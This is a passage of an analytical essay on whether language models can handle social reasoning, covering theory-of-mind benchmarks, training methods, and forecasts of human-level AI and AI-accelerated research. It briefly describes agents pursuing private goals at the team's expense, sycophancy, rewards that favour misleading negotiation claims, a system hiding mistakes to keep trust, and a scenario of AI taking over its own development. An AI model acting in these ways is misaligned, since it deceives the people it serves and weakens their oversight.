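One problem was timing. In seven cases, an agent had a fact its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one of these, the partner had already put the object on the wrong cabinet when the message naming the right one arrived. A belief question would not detect this delay, because it tests only whether an inference is right, and an agent questioned at the end would correctly say that its partner now knew about the cabinet.

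In eight cases, an agent did its physical job but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. One agent opened a fridge, as the plan required, but nobody told the agents waiting for it to be opened. People do this too. The brother may have told himself many times how much his sister did for their mother, but that doesn't help her until he tells her.

Agents also sent messages to partners who couldn't receive them, and kept asking a partner to do something in a room it wasn't allowed to enter. An agent that knows about the restriction still has to remember it while thinking about something else, which is harder than recalling it when asked. Models had the same trouble with Mary and the mouldy crisps in SimpleToM, where they had only one step to get right.

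When agents had private goals as well as a shared one, some revealed their private goals at once, which let their partners block them. Others pursued their private goals at the team's expense. Deciding what not to say is a large part of dealing with people. The sister, for example, may have good reason not to open with the price she would accept.

A correct inference can also fail to influence the listener. In one trial by Yan and colleagues, Marie correctly told her partner which box held the reward. The partner acknowledged this but didn't change its recorded preferences, and it stepped towards the other box. Its reply and its movement seem to have been almost unrelated.

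Most remedies so far force the model to connect what it believes about people to how it acts. Either a prompt makes it predict what its partner will do before it chooses, or a separate component turns beliefs into actions. GPT-5's results suggest that stronger models may need less of this help, at least when the goal states exactly which beliefs to produce in the other person. In an ordinary conversation, nobody specifies those beliefs. A sister phoning her brother, for example, has to decide for herself what he needs to know, and he may hang up before she tells him.

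## How training produces social skill and what may limit it

Language models learn their social skills in training. No programmer wrote rules telling GPT-5 how to leave Olivia with a false belief about a laptop, for example. Yet no stage of training directly rewards dealing well with people. Text prediction rewards guessing the next word, preference training rewards replies that raters like, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever someone has found a way to score.

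### What predicting text teaches

Suppose a training text tells the story of Anna's key, up to the point where she comes home and lifts the... The next word is "flowerpot". The training program penalises the model by

loss = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that goes by where the key is now might give "flowerpot" 10%, for a loss of 3.3 bits. A model that keeps track of what Anna saw might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.15. Over many such stories, adjusting the model to lower its loss strengthens anything inside it that helps to represent what a character has seen, although nobody labelled the stories as being about beliefs. Motives work the same way. In a quarrel, almost anything could follow "I'm fine", but a model that has registered the insult three lines earlier can bet on a slammed door.

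Most words in a story follow from grammar and topic, and few depend on who knows what, so a model needs a huge amount of text before tracking beliefs improves its predictions much. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes theory of mind as an ability that emerged without targeted training, as a by-product of making models and their training data bigger. The rise in scores on Kosinski's tests from one generation of models to the next fits that account. But it doesn't show that text prediction was enough by itself, because chatbots such as GPT-4 had also been through preference training.

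Training also reinforces any method that lowers a model's loss. If characters in stories about moved objects nearly always look in the old hiding place, learning that pattern works almost as well as tracking their beliefs. The pattern fails when the object is in a transparent bag, because the character can see where it is.

Text also covers some parts of social life badly. Novelists state motives that real people often keep to themselves. Advice columns print the letter and the reply but rarely what happened next, so a model trained on them learns what advisers say, which may not be what works. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, according to a February 2026 essay from The Conversation, so it covers little of how people in most societies quarrel and make up.

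### What a rater can see in one reply

In preference training, the second model that imitates the raters usually gives each reply a score r, so that for any two replies, A and B,

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, A's score is about 0.4 higher than B's. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores.

When someone asks for advice about a conflict with their brother, a rater can judge from a single reply whether it is rude, whether it notices that the person is upset, and whether it mentions the brother's side. Many people lack these skills. But the rater can't tell whether the advice would work on the brother, or whether the sympathetic opening will become annoying by the tenth time. The rater can't judge discretion either, because one reply doesn't show what the model would keep from other people. Raters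 who enjoy agreement will also reward sycophancy.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a rater misses by not knowing what a remark leads to, though the rater was GPT-4o rather than a person. GPT-4o scored individual remarks in role-played conversations from SOTOPIA, the test in which characters have private goals, and the scores were used to train a small model. When GPT-4o saw only the conversation up to each remark, the training did not improve the model's goal score on the hardest scenes, which was 6.69 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. When GPT-4o scored remarks after reading the whole conversation, the goal score rose to 7.81.

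### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers does without raters. A common version works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program marks each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The program compares each mark with the average for the group.
4. It makes the attempts that beat the average more likely in future, and the others less likely.

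If two attempts out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Mathematics and code suit this method because answers can be checked immediately and with little effort, and the result doesn't depend on who is asking. Yu and colleagues add that in these fields the intermediate steps usually have to be right for the answer to be right, so rewarding the answer also rewards good steps. In a negotiation, however, a misleading claim may secure a better deal, and a program that rewards the deal will then reward the misleading claim too.

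It is hard to say what the program should check if the task is to reconcile the brother and sister. A signed agreement about the house is easy to verify, but they might sign it and never speak again. Spending Christmas together would be a better sign, but that comes months later, and only the family knows how it went. The researchers could ask them, but the sister may say the quarrel is over because her brother finally thanked her, while he thinks he gave in to keep the peace. If the reward depended on both saying they were satisfied, it would favour advice to hide the problem.

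Delay is expensive as well. Suppose better advice raises the share of families who have made up after a year from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), telling the better advice from the worse would take about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

families for each kind of advice, and a year's wait. A computer can mark 1,560 sums in less than a second.

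Training a system to be a colleague people rightly trust is hard because people can trust someone who doesn't deserve it. If the system is rewarded for how much colleagues confide in it, or how rarely they check its work, then hiding a mistake earns as much reward as not making one, until the mistake is discovered.

### Training social reasoning directly

Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the simplest is an existing test with an answer key. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on combinations of three theory-of-mind tests, then evaluated it on tasks that weren't in its training. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-8B on harder questions and got a very different result.

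| Experiment | Test | Relation to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM | trained on | 44% | 83% |
| | FANToM | trained on | 27% | 92% |
| | OpenToM | unfamiliar | 59% | 57–62% |
| | FANToM, listing who knows a fact | unfamiliar format | 43% | 46% at best |
| Social-R1 | ToMBench-Hard | trained on | 40% | 63% |
| | ToMBench | similar | 62% | 69% |
| | six other tests, average | unfamiliar | 61% | 76% |

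HiToM tests reasoning about beliefs within beliefs, using stories generated from templates. After training on it, Sarangi and Salam's model got 73% of first-order questions right and 94% of fourth-order ones. A model that had learned to follow beliefs wouldn't do best on the longest chains of them, so this one had probably picked up a pattern in the templates. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that similar training raised a tiny model, with half a billion parameters, from 24% to 86% on HiToM's fourth-order questions. That looks like generalisation, because the training questions stopped at third order, but the same kind of pattern could produce it.

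Wu and colleagues argue that models learn shortcuts because the questions are easy and only the final answer is rewarded. Their annotators wrote 800 multiple-choice questions designed to defeat shortcuts. Human experts scored a little under 90% on these questions, and OpenAI's o3 scored 59%. The researchers used 700 of the questions for training. They also rewarded the model's reasoning for moving in order from cues in the story to mental states, goals and a response, for being sound at each step, and for being neither too short nor too long. A version trained only on answers tended to start discussing the options before it had made sense of the story.

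Yet the larger model made most of its gain on unfamiliar tests without the rewards for reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 74% on the six tests when rewarded only for its answers, compared with 76% with the full set of rewards. The smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 68% and 73%. So the harder, more varied questions may have mattered more than supervising the reasoning.

The gain was also very uneven. Scores barely moved on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, and rose by four points on a test about white lies. They jumped from 62% to 97% on SimpleToM, the test with the mouldy crisps, where models work out what Mary knows but fail to use it. GPT-5's score on SimpleToM rose from 74% to 99% when the prompt brought in the character's state of mind. Training may therefore have taught the small model to use what it could already work out. That would be useful, since users rarely supply such a prompt.

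Sotopia-RL trains conversation rather than answers to questions. The reward for each remark is the average of three scores, for progress towards the goal, for the relationship and for what the speaker learned. The results depend on who marks the conversations:

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (SOTOPIA-π) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
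| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues take the human scores as evidence that the model hasn't just learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. The improvement does seem real, but it was only half as large in the human scores as in GPT-4o's, and the human scores showed almost no benefit from adding relationship and knowledge to the reward. GPT-4o had also supplied the scores used in training, so it was evaluating a model trained on its own ratings.

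The most ambitious attempt is by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A Chinese news article, *社会智能补上AGI第三极 理解人心的新路径* (2026), announced it in July as supplying the missing "third pole" of AGI, with a test called SoMBench and a model called Zing. The figures are in the team's paper, *ZenGen* (2026), which calls the model ZenGen. The team tests the model, has a stronger model diagnose its typical mistakes, generates new questions that call for the missing skill, and trains the model on them before testing it again. Some of the rewards come from checklists. A judge model ticks off points such as whether the answer relies only on what the character could see, and the score is the weighted share of points ticked. This makes the reasoning checkable, but the checklists are generated from the reference answers, so they can't correct errors in those answers.

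The best version, with 27 billion parameters, improved its average score on five tests from 75.5% to 79.8%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78.4%. Its score rose by ten points on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, but by only about one point on ToMBench and FANToM. None of the five tests was wholly new to the model. The team based some training questions on the formats of existing tests, without reusing their items, and others on the list of abilities behind SoMBench. After the first of two training stages, the model had improved mainly at tracking beliefs and knowledge, and much less at negotiation, conflict resolution and group dynamics.

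### Whether general progress carries over

Direct training would matter less if models got better at dealing with people simply by getting better at everything else. There is good reason to expect this, because following a family quarrel takes abilities that are useful for understanding any long text, such as remembering who said what and seeing what an offer would lead to. A model that improves at these while learning to program should also get better at following quarrels.

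The opposing argument is that developers can train models hardest where a computer can check the answers and assign rewards. Mathematics and code should therefore improve faster than social skill, which would benefit only from spillover. The spillover may be small. In the experiment with HiToM's fourth-order questions, training on theory of mind left performance in mathematics unchanged.

The scores of successive models are evidence of some carry-over. On ToMBench, people scored 85.4% and GPT-4 scored about ten points lower, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. GPT-5.5 scored 84.6% in the tests for ZenGen, so the gap has almost closed, though the two models may have been tested differently. On SoMBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.1%, up from 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.5 scored 69.1%, no better than GPT-5.4's 69.4%.

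SoMBench can't show how far these models are from people, because the published ranking includes only models and the team deliberately kept harder versions of questions that models tended to get wrong.

Newer models aren't always better. Across Wu and colleagues' eight tests, GPT-4o averaged 67%, o3 74% and the later GPT-5 70%. On white lies, GPT-5 scored 47%, below GPT-4o's 53%, but prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 65%.

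Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones is a more direct test of spillover, because developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, did this on three theory-of-mind tests. In each cell, the ordinary model's score comes first:

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
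| GPT-4o and o3 | 61% → 75% | 82% → 82% | 80% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69% → 55% | 78% → 75% | 76% → 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 56% → 48% | 71% → 65% | 67% → 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 59% → 68% | 73% → 71% | 75% → 78% |

Reasoning always helped on ToMBench but never on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully transfer to theory of mind and that long deliberation can lower performance.

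The test set-up may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) wherever a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Some replies may have been cut off before reaching an answer. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B did much better, at 71%, when the researchers stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. In the tests for ZenGen, which allowed 32,768 tokens, the same model scored 66% on HiToM with reasoning on, compared with 48% in Gong and colleagues' tests. The settings differed in other ways, however, and the cap is a less convincing explanation for ToMATO, where long wrong answers were less common.

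de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models cope better when the wording of a prompt or the details of a task change. They attribute this to finding the right solution more reliably, and doubt that it involves a new kind of reasoning about minds. Reasoning can help in conversation too. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trains a model to choose how much to reason before each remark. By Yu and colleagues' account, this method reaches a goal score of 7.50 on SOTOPIA's hardest scenes, compared with 7.17 for their own, but uses over 640 tokens per remark on average. On a phone call, that might mean an awkward silence.

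General progress does carry over, then, but erratically, and apparently more slowly than in the fields that developers can check, as CogGym also found.

### No lasting memory of particular people

Some proposed limits come more from how language models work than from what developers reward. One is that a model never gets to know anyone. Its weights normally stay fixed after training, so eight months of conversation with one person leave the model itself unchanged.

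A model can keep notes, as a family doctor does, and a computer can store every word the sister has typed. Actio, a program built by the ZenGen team, supports a model as it answers, without changing the model itself. Among other things, it supplies lessons from earlier problems and a running record of what each character believes. Actio raised scores in 14 of 15 combinations of models and tests, so a model can use social information that it didn't learn in training.

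That is still far from knowing someone. Actio's tests are written questions that can be answered without any history with the person asking. Models tested on SoMBench scored about 59% on both long and short scenarios, but "long" means more than 500 characters, or about a paragraph. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile is more relevant, though it dates from 2025.

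Storing details is probably an easier problem to fix than knowing which ones to look up. In March the sister mentions in passing that her brother used to play their mother's piano. In June she asks how to word a message about clearing the house. A friend would think of the piano even though her question doesn't mention it.

### No body and no shared life

The essay from The Conversation argues that human intelligence is embodied and collective. Infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and their later abstract reasoning builds on this. On this view, a system that has only read about people lacks the experience that gives the words their meaning.

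But models have learned a great deal without that childhood experience. GPT-5.5 scores within a point of people on ToMBench. The essay also claims that AI systems don't cooperate or negotiate meaning. That goes too far, because the teams of Gemini agents in EnactToM did cooperate, though badly.

The argument is stronger for things people rarely write down. Models still have trouble reading gaze, and they understate how much manners differ between countries. Training on more pictures and video might help with some of this. Qwen3.6-27B, which also takes images, beat the text-only Qwen3-32B by ten points on SoMBench before the ZenGen team gave either model any social training. But Qwen3.6-27B is also newer, so the images may not have contributed to its lead, and SoMBench is a written test.

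Lacking a shared life with people is a different problem from lacking a body. No amount of general training could teach a model why nobody in a particular family sits in the mother's chair. A human stranger wouldn't know either, but could find out by spending a few months with the family. Whether a model could do the same depends on its memory and on whether the family wants it there.

### No personal stake

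A friend who gives the sister bad advice may lose her friendship. That gives the friend a reason to think carefully, and gives the sister a reason to believe what the friend promises. Suppose breaking a promise would gain someone g, and the relationship is worth v a month to them for another n months. Keeping the promise pays if

n × v > g.

For a chatbot, v is zero. On a related point, The Conversation's essay describes AI systems as responding to prompts without awareness, intention or accountability.

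One reply is that good advice doesn't require a stake. People hire family mediators partly because mediators have nothing to gain from either side. Another is that training can produce, in a model with nothing to lose, some of the behaviour that a stake produces in people. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a model treated its partner better, according to GPT-4o, after training that rewarded relationships as well as goals. Its relationship score on the hardest scenes rose from 2.49 to 3.41 on a scale from −5 to 5.

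This addresses the worry about care better than the worry about promises. Good behaviour in a role play shows what a model has learned to do there, but a stake in the outcome gives people reason to expect good behaviour when nobody is scoring it. The developer can be sued or lose customers, but with millions of users it has hardly any stake in this one family. If the sister follows a friend's advice and her brother stops speaking to her, the friend will hear about it for years, but if she follows the chatbot's advice, its developer will probably never find out what happened.

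## How forecasts of human-level AI are made and what they say

Some of the limits on machines' social skill could disappear within a few years if AI as a whole improves as fast as some forecasters expect. Forecasters survey experts, pool the predictions of volunteers on a website, or measure a trend and extend it. Their dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to 2116, and they differ in large part because forecasters ask about different things.

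### Asking experts

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption.

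Respondents estimated either the probability of each outcome by specified years or the year by which it would reach specified probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curves give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

Those answers can't both be right. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people picture a whole job, such as running a nursery school, which includes dealing with difficult parents. The 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had a firm date in mind. The average also changes quickly, since a similar survey a year earlier had put the first milestone in 2060.

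Both definitions include social tasks, but AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury. It wouldn't count against the machine if the brother and sister would accept only a human mediator, but it would if the machine gave worse advice than a human.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These occupations include psychotherapist, diplomat and manager, so the definition requires social ability. The experts' median answer was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for when was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters,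 who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

The "if so" pushes the overall median later. Taking the experts' figures at face value, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and it doesn't reach 50% until some years afterwards. Multiplying one group median by another is only approximate, but a headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would be wrong.

### Pooling forecasts on a website

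On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a range of dates for an event, and the site combines the entries into a running median. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters had answered its question on "weakly general AI" and about 1,900 had answered the one on the "first general AI system". In each case, a single system has to meet all the conditions:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
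|---|---|---|
| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Conversation | a typed Turing test, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile on a school mathematics exam | 90% on average across a broad set of exams, and at least 75% on each; 90% on interview-level programming problems |
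| Action | explore every room of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

The two-hour test only requires a machine to pass as human, but it is adversarial, meaning that the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine. It is much harder than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed as human. Over two hours, a judge could send a voice message, return to something from the first ten minutes, or pretend to take offence.

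The October 2032 median is also not a forecast of when machines will pass the conversation test. The question resolves when a system has met all of the conditions, and the median doesn't show which one forecasters expect to be met last. Someone who expected machines to pass the conversation test in 2028 but not to build the model car until 2032 would enter 2032.

Unlike most survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters are scored for accuracy, which gives them a reason to think carefully. However, they get little feedback for years on questions about the 2030s. Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to forecast when it will arrive.

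### How a definition moves the date

Suppose a forecaster divides human-level AI into ten abilities and gives each an 80% chance of arriving by 2035, independently of the others. If AGI requires all ten, the chance of AGI by 2035 is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

If it requires any six of the ten, the chance is about 97%. The forecaster's beliefs about the technology are the same in both cases, but one median falls well before 2035 and the other well after it. The gap would be smaller in practice because the same advances help with several abilities, so they would tend to arrive together. It could still easily be decades if one ability is much harder than the rest. If that ability is dealing with people, forecasts for "most cognitive tasks" and "every occupation" could have very different dates.

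### How long a task a machine can do

The third method needs a measure that works over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary test scores are unsuitable because models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by grading each task according to how long it takes a skilled person, which puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale.

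METR has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the task and not how long the model works, which may be a few minutes. The time horizon at 80% success is shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

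Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, according to the METR researcher Megan Kinniment, whom 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, cites. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At four months each, the 3.8 doublings needed to reach month-long tasks would take about 15 months, ending around May 2027. At METR's average since 2019 of 196 days per doubling, they would end around February 2028. In July 2025, METR's trend had implied early 2030.

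The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours as 5.3 to 66 hours. Repeating the calculation from each end gives:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | July 2026 | October 2026 |

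So uncertainty about one model's score moves the date further than the choice between the two doubling times does. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. But in January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and a score of 12 hours within weeks convinced her that she had been too cautious.

METR treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few long tasks. To tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon, it needs plenty of tasks that the first usually fails and the second usually completes. In January 2026 its set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured how long people took on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Near the top of the range, a few lucky successes or bad estimates can shift a model's horizon by many hours. METR also found that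 the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

A month-long horizon would not amount to human-level AI in any of the senses above. The tasks behind the trend are mostly self-contained software work with nobody to consult, while most projects that take people a month involve other people. A model with a 167-hour horizon could do half of the self-contained programming jobs that take a person a month, but the horizon would not measure whether the model could manage programmers. Gains in coding also carry over to social reasoning inconsistently.

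### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Extending a trend assumes that progress keeps the same pace. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the pace should rise, and dates calculated from the old trend will be too late.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let METR investigate whether its AI research and development was speeding up. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks on internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

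The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR plotted this number against time for each Anthropic model, including unreleased ones. The slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

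The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

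According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also says that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, the estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more of the research.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead, so its own claims call for caution. METR is independent and took no payment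 for the work, which eases this concern.

The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic has promised extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August the company said that its models hadn't reached that point, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July already had.

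### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new dates. This small forecasting group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. It uses three milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Social ability required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | very little |
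| Superhuman AI Researcher | an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | little |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work | yes, at the level of the best specialists |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, and they give the Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may not hold, because Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked the leading companies to slow down, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the companies slow down substantially and neither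 milestone is reached by the end of 2027, that would not make the forecasts wrong.

The definition doesn't explain why this forecast differs from others. Beating top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the easier milestone more than twenty years later. They answered before METR's report, which may account for some of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about whether automated research would quickly produce all other abilities, including the skills of a family mediator.

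Lifland and colleagues take from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The figure is easy to reproduce approximately. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

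| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

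The last method runs a simulation of AI progress many times with different assumptions and discards the runs that don't reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Few runs remain, and they involve unusually fast progress. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.2, the filter has kept the wrong runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on the same evidence, much of it from one company, so averaging their forecasts won't remove an error they share. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors but doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

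Their dates have also moved a lot. By the end of 2025 they had moved them later, putting superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Eli Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

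Some of these shifts came from judgement rather than measurement. In April, for instance, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

Others who expect fast progress think forecasts of 2027 are too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

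### What happens in real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts like these rest on tasks much tidier than real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents used inside their own companies, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long.

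Part of that gap comes from whose working times set the scale. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and METR estimated that a specialist who already knows the work could be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or roughly two doublings. If real-work horizons also doubled every four months, they would reach any given length seven or eight months after benchmark horizons did.

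Naam's more serious objection is that horizons don't double as fast as the forecasts implied. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast from June to October, so the gap between the forecasts and actual growth is widening.

OpenAI's own figures show both slow and fast progress. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives:

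| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. But the pattern helps explain the dispute, because the agents quickly got better at completing long tasks about half the time and only slowly became dependable on short ones.

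Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A programmer can run an agent four times, test the results and keep the one that works, but the sister can't do that with a phone call to her brother.

The forecasters' best answer is that their newest dates don't depend on task length. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had already said that the time-horizon method has huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters now rely more on signs of how much AI speeds up research. AI that does thousands of 16-minute tasks could speed up research a great deal, even if a person still has to combine the results. METR estimates how fast the models improve, so its estimate should include that contribution, however messy the work.

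Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. The forecasters' answer therefore holds up against the point about task length, but it depends almost entirely on an estimate whose best evidence is secret.

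### Reasons for slower progress

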